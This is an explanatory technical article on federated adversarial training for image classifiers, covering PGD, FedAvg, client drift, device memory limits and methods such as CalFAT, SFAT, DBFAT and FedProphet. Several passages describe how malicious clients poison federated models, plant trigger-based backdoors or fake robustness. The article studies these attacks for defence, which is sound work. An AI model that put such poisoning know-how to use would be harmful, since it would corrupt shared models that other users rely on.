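# Federated and on-device defences against adversarial attacks, and how malicious clients can poison them

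## Adversarial attacks, federated learning and the case for moving defences to devices

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, an image classifier may read a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign, though any driver would still recognise it. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs against their own model during training and correct the model on each one. This takes a great deal of computing, usually in a data centre. In federated learning, the phones, sensors or office machines that hold the data train the model and send only their model updates to a server, which averages them. The finished model can also run on the device, so the defence operates where hostile inputs arrive.

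Using federated learning to train defences against adversarial attacks is appealing, but it may allow anyone with a device to contribute to the training, and some contributors may want the defence to fail.

### Adversarial examples and the training that resists them

Testing a defence requires a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. For images, the usual limit applies to each colour value. Digital images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a bound of 8/255 lets an attacker shift each one by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. The attacker can shift each of these 3,072 values in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, and the small changes add up.

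Much later work builds on the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $w$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change $\delta$ can alter each value in the input by at most $\varepsilon$. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The defender then chooses weights that keep the loss small even under that change, which is the outer minimum. If the whole expression were near zero, no permitted change would fool the model.

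Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which has three steps:

1. Start from a random point within the bound around the original image.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each colour value (the gradient), and move every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge, then return to step 2.

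In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(w,x^{t},y)\big)$$

With a bound of 8, a colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient keeps pushing it upwards in steps of 2, it goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. (The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Adversarial training then updates the model's weights as usual on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats the procedure for the next batch.

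To test how well PGD approximates the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their experiments covered only two small image sets, and the guarantee in the formula holds only to the extent that PGD finds the worst case.

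Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because adversarial accuracy varies from one attack to another. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2. Its adversarial accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

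Those scores are old, but the trade-off they show remains. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still count adversarial training among three families of defence that have held up against stronger attacks. They also list the same drawbacks, that it usually lowers clean accuracy and requires a lot of computation. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so seven steps plus the weight update take eight rounds of passes, where ordinary training takes one. Robustness also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned nothing useful and gave the same answer to every image. The extra computation and larger network are harder to accommodate on a phone than in a data centre.

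The 8/255 bound is also a research convention that real attackers need not follow. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Investigators found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without using gradients. High adversarial accuracy under PGD is evidence about one well-defined class of attack.

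### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. In each round of training, the server picks a random fraction of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data, typically for several passes, and returns the new weights, while the data stay on the device. The server then averages the returned weights and starts the next round.

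The averaging rule, FedAvg, gives each client influence in proportion to its data. If $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of training examples on client $k$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ the weights that client returns, then

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\;w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Suppose the model has a single weight, which the server broadcasts as 0.5. Client A trains on 100 photographs and returns 0.9, and client B trains on 300 and returns 0.1. The new shared weight is (100 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.1) / 400 = 0.3. The server does the same for each of the millions of weights in a real model.

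When McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit classifiers, the result was bad if the classifiers had started from different random weights, but better than either classifier on the full training set if they had started from the same ones. This is why each round of federated learning begins with the server sending the same model to the participating clients.

Clients train at length between averages to save bandwidth. The 2016 work assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, and phones that take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, perhaps a few times a day. Local computation seemed a negligible constraint by comparison. By doing more local computation per round, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme that averages after a single gradient step.

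Long local training has a drawback when clients hold different kinds of data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same source. The data on phones are non-IID, since one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, and some people write in British English and others in American. Training on such data pulls each local model towards its owner's habits, and the models move further apart the longer they train locally, an effect called client drift.

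A toy case shows how too much local training can harm the shared model when clients' losses differ. Two clients have equal amounts of data and train a model with one weight. Client A's loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, lowest at $w=1$. Client B's is $\tfrac92w^2$, which is much steeper and lowest at $w=0$. The average of the two losses is lowest at $w=0.1$. If each client takes one small gradient step per round, the shared weight settles there. If each trains to its own minimum, A returns 1 and B returns 0 in every round, so the shared weight stays at 0.5 however many rounds are run. The average loss there is 0.625, against 0.225 at the true optimum.

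Real networks are less fragile than this. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg still worked on non-IID data in their experiments, but they were training ordinary models.

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, took what they believed to be the first steps in combining the two kinds of training, and named the combination federated adversarial training. Each client makes adversarial examples from its own data and trains on them, so the shared objective becomes

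$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P_k}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

where $\mathcal P_k$ is the data on client $k$ and $n$ the total number of examples. The expensive inner maximum now sits on the device, and the server is left with an average. On handwritten characters divided among 3,500 users, training at the usual settings failed to converge. Client drift cannot be the whole explanation, because Zizzo and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained on those characters in one place, with no clients at all.

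A client in federated learning can be a personal device or an institution. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit rating of small enterprises among the deployments. In the cross-device setting, the clients are a huge, anonymous population of phones, any of which may drop out halfway through a round. In the cross-silo setting, they are a small group of institutions, such as banks or hospitals, that can sign contracts, run proper servers and take part in every round. Memory limits and missing participants are mainly a problem with phones. Malicious participants are a problem in both settings, but a consortium at least knows whom it admitted, though each of its few members has far more weight in the average.

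### Attacks on the input and attacks on the training

Vassilev and colleagues organise their taxonomy around when an attack happens. In evasion, the attacker feeds adversarial examples to a trained model without changing the model. This requires only control over an input, though knowledge of the weights (white-box access) makes the attack stronger. Poisoning corrupts the model during training, so the attacker needs some influence over the training process.

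In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or alters examples, for instance by mislabelling them, but does not change the training procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues find model poisoning most common in federated learning and in supply chains, because a federated client is supposed to send weights. The server cannot see the data behind an update or tell whether any training took place.

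Poisoners also have different goals. Some want to make the model less accurate overall. In federated learning this usually requires controlling a large share of the clients, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and ordinary accuracy checks tend to reveal it. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. An image classifier with a backdoor might score normally on every test but still assign any picture with a certain small patch to a class the attacker chose. Attackers can plant a backdoor through data, updates or both. Zhang and colleagues call the combined kind "hybrid" attacks, while the NIST taxonomy classes many of the same methods as model poisoning. A backdoor in a federated model often fades once the malicious clients stop taking part, although researchers have found ways to make it last longer.

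Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. The cases they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, large-scale attempts on Gmail's spam filter at about the same time, and a malware classification service. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Federated learning among phones does the same by design, so the usual argument that attackers cannot reach the training is weaker here.

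A federated defence therefore faces evasion and poisoning at once, and the two interact. Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion but does nothing to stop a poisoned update. At the start of each round, the server sends the full weights to every chosen client, which gives a malicious client white-box access it can use for evasion later. A poisoner can also target the robustness itself. Zizzo and colleagues built an attack that left the shared model looking robust under a standard PGD test, while modified attacks still broke it.

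### What moving the defence to devices promises, and what it costs

The argument for moving defences to edge devices, meaning those outside the data centre, rests on claims about computing, speed and privacy that all need testing.

Sharing the computation across devices relieves the server of nearly all the training work but does not reduce the total. The judgement that local computation is negligible dates from 2016 and concerned ordinary training. With seven-step PGD, a phone does about eight times as much computation per batch, on a larger model, so training takes longer and uses more battery.

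Running a model on the device can shorten response times, wherever the model was trained. A company can train centrally and ship the model to phones, or train on phones and answer from the cloud. A local model avoids the round trip to a server and works without a connection, but a slow chip can easily take longer than the network would have. Whether the user gets an answer sooner depends on the model's size, the processor and the network, so it has to be measured on actual devices.

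Raw data stay on the device, and McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. But an update can still reveal a lot. In a simple text model that represents a message by the words in it, for example, the update shows exactly which words the user typed. One way to address this is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all updates, but this also hides any poisoned update from inspection.

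Despite these benefits, federated learning has to coordinate many clients, run on small devices and cope with bad participants. A training round cannot finish until enough clients respond, and those that respond are not a random sample. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British users who charge their phones at different hours, so the time of day affects which variety of English the model learns. They left clients that never respond and clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work, and later researchers had to address both.

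Memory is often the tightest limit on the device. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *FedProphet* that a model needs more capacity to be both accurate and robust, and that many phones and household gadgets lack the memory to train a model that large. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, the larger network needed five times as much memory as the smaller one. A device can move parts of the model to and from storage, but it has to do this again at every PGD step, and the waiting can take up most of the training time.

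Malicious clients are the hardest of the three to quantify. In the two-client example above, A holds a quarter of the data, so the shared weight moves by a quarter of whatever A adds to its answer, and FedAvg doesn't limit what A may add. Servers can instead use robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of outlying updates, but an honest client with unusual data also sends an outlying update. Zizzo and colleagues worried that heavy trimming of updates could damage adversarial robustness, and left open whether one federated system can resist both malicious clients and adversarial examples.

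## Training a robust model across many devices

In federated adversarial training (FAT), each client generates adversarial examples against its own copy of the model and trains on them. The rest of the federated round stays the same.

### What each client computes

The protocol that Zizzo and colleagues proposed in 2020 mixes altered and unaltered examples. A client works through its data in minibatches of $N$ examples, turns $K$ of them into adversarial examples with PGD, and leaves the other $N-K$ as they are. It then computes one gradient over the whole minibatch:

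$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_w L\big(w,\,x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{adv}},\,y^{(i)}\big)+\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_w L\big(w,\,x^{(i)},\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

The first sum trains the model to resist attacks, and the second keeps it accurate on ordinary inputs. With $K/N=1$ the client trains on adversarial examples only, and with $K/N=0$ the protocol is plain federated learning. Once a client has received the current weights, its part of the round goes like this:

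1. It takes a minibatch and runs PGD on $K$ of the examples, using the weights it holds at that moment.
2. It computes the gradient above and takes one training step.
3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 for an agreed number of minibatches or passes through its data, then returns its weights for the server to average.

A client's first training step changes the weights it received from the server. From then on, each client generates adversarial examples against a slightly different model, which causes problems when the clients' data differ.

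### Where the computing goes

Training on an adversarial example takes $k+1$ forward-backward passes, $k$ for the PGD steps and one for the weight update. A clean example needs only the weight-update pass, so a minibatch of $N$ examples, $K$ of them adversarial, averages $1+kK/N$ passes per example.

Take ten PGD steps on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with every image made adversarial, and share the images equally among 51 clients. One pass through the data then costs:

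| Training | Total passes | Passes on the server | Passes on each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in one place | 50,000 | 50,000 | – |
| Adversarial, in one place | 550,000 | 550,000 | – |
| Ordinary, federated | 50,000 | 0 | about 980 |
| Adversarial, federated | 550,000 | 0 | about 10,800 |

The server only has to average the clients' models, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight per client. An image network uses each weight at least once to classify a picture, so combining 51 models takes no more arithmetic than classifying about 51 pictures. Making only half of each minibatch adversarial cuts the total from 550,000 passes to 300,000, wherever the training happens.

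The real total is probably higher, because FAT also converges more slowly than ordinary federated learning (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *CalFAT*). Cost estimates in this literature can omit the multiplier. *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2024) calls the extra cost of its method negligible. It counts a factor of 2 for training on a clean and an adversarial copy of each image, but leaves out the PGD steps that make the adversarial copy. With ten steps, the factor would be 12.

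Taking fewer steps to make each adversarial example reduces the computation needed for training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step the size of the whole bound, so training needs two passes per example. *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, uses FGSM because its clients have little computing power. However, training against a weak attack may give weak robustness. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a model trained with a plain one-step method classified 47.66% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under ten-step PGD, compared with 54.83% for an established multi-step method. A refined one-step method beat the multi-step one with about a tenth of the computation. Those models were trained in one place, so the result may not carry over to clients with different data.

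### How much robustness survives the split

Zizzo and colleagues first tested FAT under easy conditions. They split three standard image sets equally among 51 clients, had every client take part in every round, and made half of each minibatch adversarial. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The table gives their 2020 results in per cent, with adversarial accuracy measured under PGD.

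| Dataset | Adversarial accuracy, centralised | Adversarial accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, centralised | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.76 | 90.92 | 99.15 | 99.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.35 | 69.41 | 89.33 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.58 | 35.59 | 75.20 | 70.29 |

The losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial accuracy fell by 11 points and clean accuracy by less than one, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the drop. The drop is also puzzling, because on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the clients sent their updates after a single minibatch, which left their models almost no time to diverge.

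FE-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, was the harder test. It has 62 classes, and each user's images form one client's data. Three clients took part in each of 2,500 rounds, so a typical client trained only about twice. FAT at first failed to converge on this dataset, whether half or all of each minibatch was adversarial.

Federated adversarial training worked when Zizzo and colleagues made only 10% of each minibatch adversarial for the first 200 rounds, then 80% for the remaining 2,300. The model reached 33.69% accuracy under attack and 72.28% on clean data. Ordinary federated training reached 0% and 82.61%. Centralised adversarial training, which also needed to start with few adversarial examples, reached 37.21% and 82.11%. Splitting the training among users therefore lowered accuracy under attack by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by almost 10.

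The 33.69% warrants caution for two reasons. When Zizzo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 100 PGD iterations and 40 random restarts, adversarial accuracy fell by 10 to 20% for all FE-MNIST models, and they could not explain why. The result also depended on tuning. Jumping to 50% adversarial examples instead of 80% gave 27.68%, and waiting until round 400 to jump slowed convergence considerably. In a real federation, nobody can look at the data to tune these settings, and each trial run drains participants' batteries.

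### Why adversarial training pushes clients apart

An attack increases the disagreement between clients. Suppose, for example, that a model gives each photograph a score, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and one weight, the bias, shifts all scores by the same amount. Under the usual logistic loss, a cat photograph with score $s$ pushes the bias upwards with force $1/(1+e^{s})$. The force is 0.12 at a score of 2, but rises to 0.5 if an attacker lowers the score to 0. Dog photographs push the bias downwards in the same way.

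In a data centre, each minibatch contains both cats and dogs, so their opposing effects on the model's bias term roughly cancel. If client A has only cats and client B only dogs, these effects don't cancel until the server averages the two models. At first, each client pushes the bias term towards its own class about four times as hard as it would in ordinary training.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, observed this in real networks. They measured client drift as the distance between each client's weights and the average, and found that it grew as they made the local attack stronger. They also found that adversarial accuracy under FAT dropped late in training, compared with centralised adversarial training. They suggest the likely cause is that each client's model is biased towards its own data, and so are the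 adversarial examples it generates, though they don't claim to have proved this.

In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Moving from IID to non-IID data lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary federated training from 78.80% to 61.10%. With PGD adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 58.75% to 15.27%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The drop is not always this large. In another comparison in the same paper, with almost identical IID scores, federated training with PGD adversarial training reached 46.84% on non-IID data.

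More adversarial training can even reduce robustness. *RobQFL* (2025) studied federated learning with quantum models on MNIST. When each client held only a few digits, a combined measure of robustness across attack strengths fell by 49%, and the models with no adversarial training did best. The paper gives the same explanation, that adversarial training increases the conflict between client gradients until they cancel. Because quantum models are unusual, this is only weak evidence about ordinary networks.

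### Correcting for different data

Researchers have tried to reduce the conflict by changing the server's averaging method, the client's loss, or what the client compares its model with.

SFAT, a method from Zhu and colleagues, changes how the server averages the clients' models. Each client sends its adversarial loss along with its model weights. The server ranks the clients by loss, weighted by amount of data, and gives those with the lowest values more influence. In a typical setting, the favoured clients count 1.2 times as much as the others. With five equal clients and one favoured, its share of the average rises from 20% to 23.1%, and the other four drop to 19.2% each.

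Zhu and colleagues give less weight to the clients that find the attack hardest, although the model may have the most to learn from them. Giving those clients more weight worked worse. They also report that the favoured client kept changing in one run, so the method did not shut out the same participants every time. The same reweighting lowered accuracy in ordinary federated training, which supports their view that it corrects something specific to adversarial training. They do not address the risk that a malicious client could gain influence by reporting a low loss, since the server relies on the loss each client reports.

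CalFAT, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the client's loss to deal with skewed labels. Suppose 90% of a client's photographs show cats and 10% show dogs. Under the ordinary loss, a model with nothing else to go on learns to favour cats by $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$, and a client with the opposite mix learns to favour dogs by as much. CalFAT adds the logarithm of each class's local share, $\pi_i$, to the model's scores $f$ inside the loss:

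$$-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}_{y}\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\log\pi_i\big)$$

The added term accounts for the 90/10 split, so the model's own scores can stay equal, and both clients learn the same thing. Each client computes its class shares locally without having to reveal them. Chen and colleagues prove that the differences between local models vanish as the amount of local data grows, provided that pictures of a given class follow the same distribution on every client. That assumption fails if one person photographs cats at night and another in daylight.

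DBFAT, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, makes two changes on the client. The first gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. The client counts the PGD steps $d_i$ needed to make the model misclassify example $i$, and sets that example's weight to $1-d_i/\sum_j d_j$. If three images take 1, 3 and 6 steps, their weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The second change adds a penalty when the local model's prediction on an adversarial example differs from the shared model's prediction on the clean original. This gives every client the same reference, but the device has to run a second copy of the model. On CIFAR-10, removing the example weights lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and average adversarial accuracy by 1.9 points, and removing the penalty lowered each by about one point.

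FedBAT, from Qiao and colleagues, also uses a shared reference, built from the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from an image before it produces an output. Each client uploads the average features of its clean images for each class, and the server averages these across clients. In later rounds, clients add a penalty to the training loss for adversarial examples whose features are far from the shared average for their class. The rest of the loss is an adjustable mix of the losses on clean and adversarial images.

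All four papers report improvements over plain FAT on non-IID CIFAR-10. The table gives results in per cent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that usually finds more errors than PGD alone.

| Method | Clean accuracy: plain FAT | Clean accuracy: method | AutoAttack accuracy: plain FAT | AutoAttack accuracy: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalFAT (2022) | 46.96 | 64.69 | 22.47 | 22.91 |
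| SFAT (2023) | 58.13 | 63.36 | 29.17 | 31.66 |
| DBFAT (2023) | 15.27 | 52.24 | 8.63 | 21.20 |
| FedBAT (2024) | 43.28 | 45.98 | 20.24 | 20.70 |

In the columns for plain FAT, the clean accuracy of nominally the same baseline ranges from 15% to 58%, because each group chose its own network, number of clients and way of splitting the data. A method's apparent gain therefore depends heavily on how badly plain FAT did in that setting.

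Clean accuracy also improves more than robustness. CalFAT gained 4.4 points over the baseline under PGD with 20 steps, but only 0.4 under AutoAttack. SFAT's gain of 2.5 points under AutoAttack is more convincing, although it shrank to 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. CalFAT's clearest benefit was on photographs of house numbers, where plain FAT scored 19.55%, about what a model would get by answering "1" every time. CalFAT reached 84.15% clean accuracy there and 32.57% under AutoAttack.

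Qiao and colleagues also compared the earlier methods under the same conditions, with five clients, a small network and a tenth of the data. The choice of method hardly affected robustness on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, where plain FAT scored 20.24%, CalFAT 20.28%, DBFAT 19.84% and their own FedBAT 20.70%. The test was fairly easy, since plain FAT did about as well on non-IID data as on IID data, which left the other methods little loss to recover. CalFAT's own experiments used a more uneven data split.

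With 100 clients, ten of them taking part in each round, all the methods did worse and the differences between them remained small. Plain FAT fell to 24.40% clean accuracy and 15.60% under AutoAttack, while FedBAT scored 25.32% and 15.84%. Ordinary federated training had 37.24% clean accuracy in the same setting. The number of clients seems to matter more than any of these corrections, at least for small networks.

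### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried sharing some data across clients. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) found that on CIFAR-10, going from IID data to clients with only two classes each reduced clean accuracy from 66.23% to 26.67% and adversarial accuracy from 51.51% to 24.54%. Adding shared IID data to the clients' training sets, at 40% sharing, raised clean accuracy to 70.09% and adversarial accuracy to 54.79%, slightly better than on the original IID split.

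This supports the idea that differences between clients cause much of the loss. Using shared data as a remedy gives up some of the purpose of federated learning, because somebody has to collect and distribute that data. A company might use public images, but a group of hospitals may have nothing it can share. The adversarial scores also look high next to the earlier ones because Dang and colleagues appear to have measured them against one-step FGSM. They claim to beat CalFAT by 43.3%, but they compare a score of 50.17% with the 35.03% that Chen and colleagues published for FGSM under a different set-up.

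FedProx and SCAFFOLD are standard remedies for client drift in ordinary federated learning. FedProx penalises local weights for moving far from the shared ones, and SCAFFOLD estimates each client's drift and subtracts it. In 2023 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, both slightly raised FAT's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, from 29.17% to 30.11% with FedProx and 31.03% with SCAFFOLD.

In *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2026) found the opposite with vision transformers, a newer kind of image network that divides a picture into patches. FedProx, SCAFFOLD and a third correction, FedGate, all gave lower adversarial accuracy than plain FedAvg and needed up to twice the communication per round. It is unclear whether the architecture explains the reversal, because the researchers left a matched test with a conventional network for future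 work.

FedWAvg compares the last layer of each client's model with that of the shared model and gives more weight to clients whose last layers point in a similar direction. The last layer turns features into class scores, so label skew affects it most. The FedWAvg paper reports better adversarial accuracy when the data are highly skewed. It also stresses that the method gives no protection against a malicious client, since every participant keeps some minimum weight.

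Another option is to give each client its own version of the model. *Lorica* (2025) has clients train small add-on modules, called adapters, to fit a robust model to their own data. It also notes that most FAT methods assume every client is honest. The methods described above all make this assumption, since they treat an unusual update as a sign of unusual data.

The newest of these results concern transfer attacks, in which attackers who never see the model make adversarial examples against a substitute and hope these also fool the real one. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that federated models without adversarial training had clean accuracy of about 88 to 98%, but often less than 1% under such attacks. Models therefore need robust training even if their weights are kept secret. Non-IID data made undefended models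 slightly harder to attack this way, because the attacker's substitute had learned from a different mix of data. The proposed defence improved on earlier FAT methods with both IID and non-IID data.

### Certified robustness through added noise

All the adversarial accuracies above describe attacks somebody has tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the class the model predicts most often. If that class has probability $p_A$, the runner-up has $p_B$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change smaller than

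$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and $R$ measures the total size of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. An attacker who shifts every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of size 1.74, so this guarantee would not cover the largest changes that the PGD tests allow.

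Training a model for smoothing suits weak devices, because clients only add noise to their images, without any PGD steps. Prediction is the slow part. In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the class and another 100,000 to bound its probability. That is acceptable for testing a model before release, but far too slow for a phone that has to certify each photograph as it arrives.

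Alfarra and colleagues tested whether clients gain robustness by training together. Their main test used rotations, for which a similar guarantee exists. When they split CIFAR-10 among only four clients, each had enough data to train a robust model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, federated training improved certified accuracy by more than 20% over local training. They split the data at random, so clients whose data differ from one another might gain less. In another experiment, clients trained an ordinary model together, then each fine-tuned it locally on noisy or rotated images. This also improved robustness substantially. A federation could therefore do the resource-intensive shared training once and let each client choose its own protection.

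### Simulation and deployment

The accuracy figures for FAT come from simulations. Researchers usually divide a public image set into pieces, treat each piece as a client and train on ordinary research hardware. Zhang, Li and colleagues, for example, simulated 100 clients on eight data-centre GPUs. FE-MNIST is somewhat closer to real use because each piece belongs to an individual user, but the training was still simulated.

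Companies use federated learning in production. Alfarra and colleagues list several such deployments but do not link any of them to adversarial training. Simulations can show how accurate a model becomes under a chosen split of the data, but not whether people would leave their phones plugged in for eleven times the usual computation, or how many devices would drop out before finishing it.

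## Fitting adversarial training into a device's memory and compute

A phone needs far more memory to train a model than to run it. During training it has to hold:

- the weights of the network
- the gradients, one number per weight, which set the direction of the next update
- the optimiser state, which is whatever the training rule remembers between steps (with momentum, a running average of past gradients, this is one more number per weight)
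- the activations, meaning the outputs of every layer for every image in the minibatch, which the backward pass needs to compute the gradients

At four bytes per number, the weights, gradients and momentum together take 12 bytes per weight. The memory for activations depends instead on the size of the images and the minibatch. The first layer of VGG16, an image network with 16 layers, has fewer than 2,000 weights but turns each CIFAR-10 picture into 65,536 numbers, so its activations for a minibatch of 64 take about 17 MB. One of the later layers has 2.4 million weights, which take 28 MB with their gradients and momentum, while its activations take only about 2 MB. Tang and colleagues put the total at 302 MB for VGG16, and at 1,130 MB for ResNet34, another standard network, on larger photographs.

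PGD barely raises this peak, because the device can discard the activations of one step before it starts the next. Adversarial training needs more memory mainly because it needs a larger network. A robust model has to classify every permitted version of an image correctly, which takes a more complicated decision boundary than classifying only the original.

How much a larger network helps depends on the dataset. Tang and colleagues ran FAT on a small network and on a large one that needed five times the memory. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, the large network raised adversarial accuracy from 13.49% to 19.76% and clean accuracy from 25.64% to 46.56%. On CIFAR-10, it raised adversarial accuracy only from 54.33% to 56.76%, but clean accuracy rose from 66.57% to 79.74%. On an easy dataset, a small network can therefore keep most of the large network's robustness, though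 its clean accuracy is much lower.

### Why moving data in and out of memory is slow

A device can use swapping to train a network that is too large for its memory. It keeps most of the weights, activations and optimiser state in storage, loads the part it needs for the current layer, then writes that part back to make room for the next layer.

Suppose a device has 60 MB free for VGG16 and has to move the remaining 240 MB or so once in every forward-backward pass. Tang and colleagues list a storage speed of 1.5 GB per second for the graphics processor in Apple's A12 phone chip. At that speed, each transfer takes 0.16 seconds. Ordinary training makes one pass per minibatch, so a round of 30 minibatches includes about 5 seconds of waiting. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps makes eleven passes per minibatch, which increases the waiting to 53 seconds, and a faster processor would not shorten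 it.

Earlier methods avoided swapping by giving weak devices less to train. In partial training, each client trains the network with some of the neurons left out, and the server averages each weight over the clients that trained it. In knowledge distillation, clients train smaller networks, and the server trains a large one to imitate them. Both work in ordinary federated learning, but they do poorly with adversarial training. With FedRolex, a partial-training method, the large CIFAR-10 network reached 67.14% clean and 54.13% adversarial accuracy, almost exactly what the small network achieved by itself. With FedDF, a distillation method, it reached 47.77% and 24.88%.

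The likely reason is that each client makes its own thin or small network robust, and this robustness doesn't transfer to a large network with a different structure. Tang and colleagues call this mismatch "objective inconsistency".

### Training the network one module at a time

Another way to save memory is to split the network by depth into modules, each made of a few neighbouring layers at their full width. To train a module without the rest of the network, the client attaches a small extra layer that predicts the class from the module's output. The error of this prediction is called the module's exit loss. After training, the developers discard every extra layer except the last module's and join the modules into the full network.

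Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined this idea with FAT in *FADE*. They first tested whether weak devices could skip adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, when only 20 of 100 clients trained adversarially and the rest trained normally, adversarial accuracy fell from 33.27% to 19.22%, while clean accuracy rose from 64.73% to 74.77%. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial accuracy fell from 66.93% to 48.61%. They concluded that weak devices have to take part in adversarial training.

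In FADE, each device splits the network into modules that fit its own budget, so a sensor might have many small modules and a laptop one or two large ones. In every round, each chosen client picks one of its modules at random, trains it adversarially and uploads it. The server then averages each layer over the clients that trained it. Tang and colleagues proved that the exit losses converge under common assumptions, but this doesn't guarantee that the full network's loss converges.

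Tang and colleagues presented FedProphet, the successor to FADE, at the MLSys conference in 2025. The server builds each module by adding layers until another would exceed the memory of the weakest client. The clients train the modules in order, all working on the first until it stops improving. They then freeze it and use its outputs as the inputs to the second, so that later modules don't have to learn from inputs that keep changing as earlier ones train.

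#### What makes the whole chain robust

An attacker changes only the image, but this also changes the features that each module passes to the next. Each module therefore needs training against changes to its own input. The client trains the first module on altered images and the later ones on features altered with PGD.

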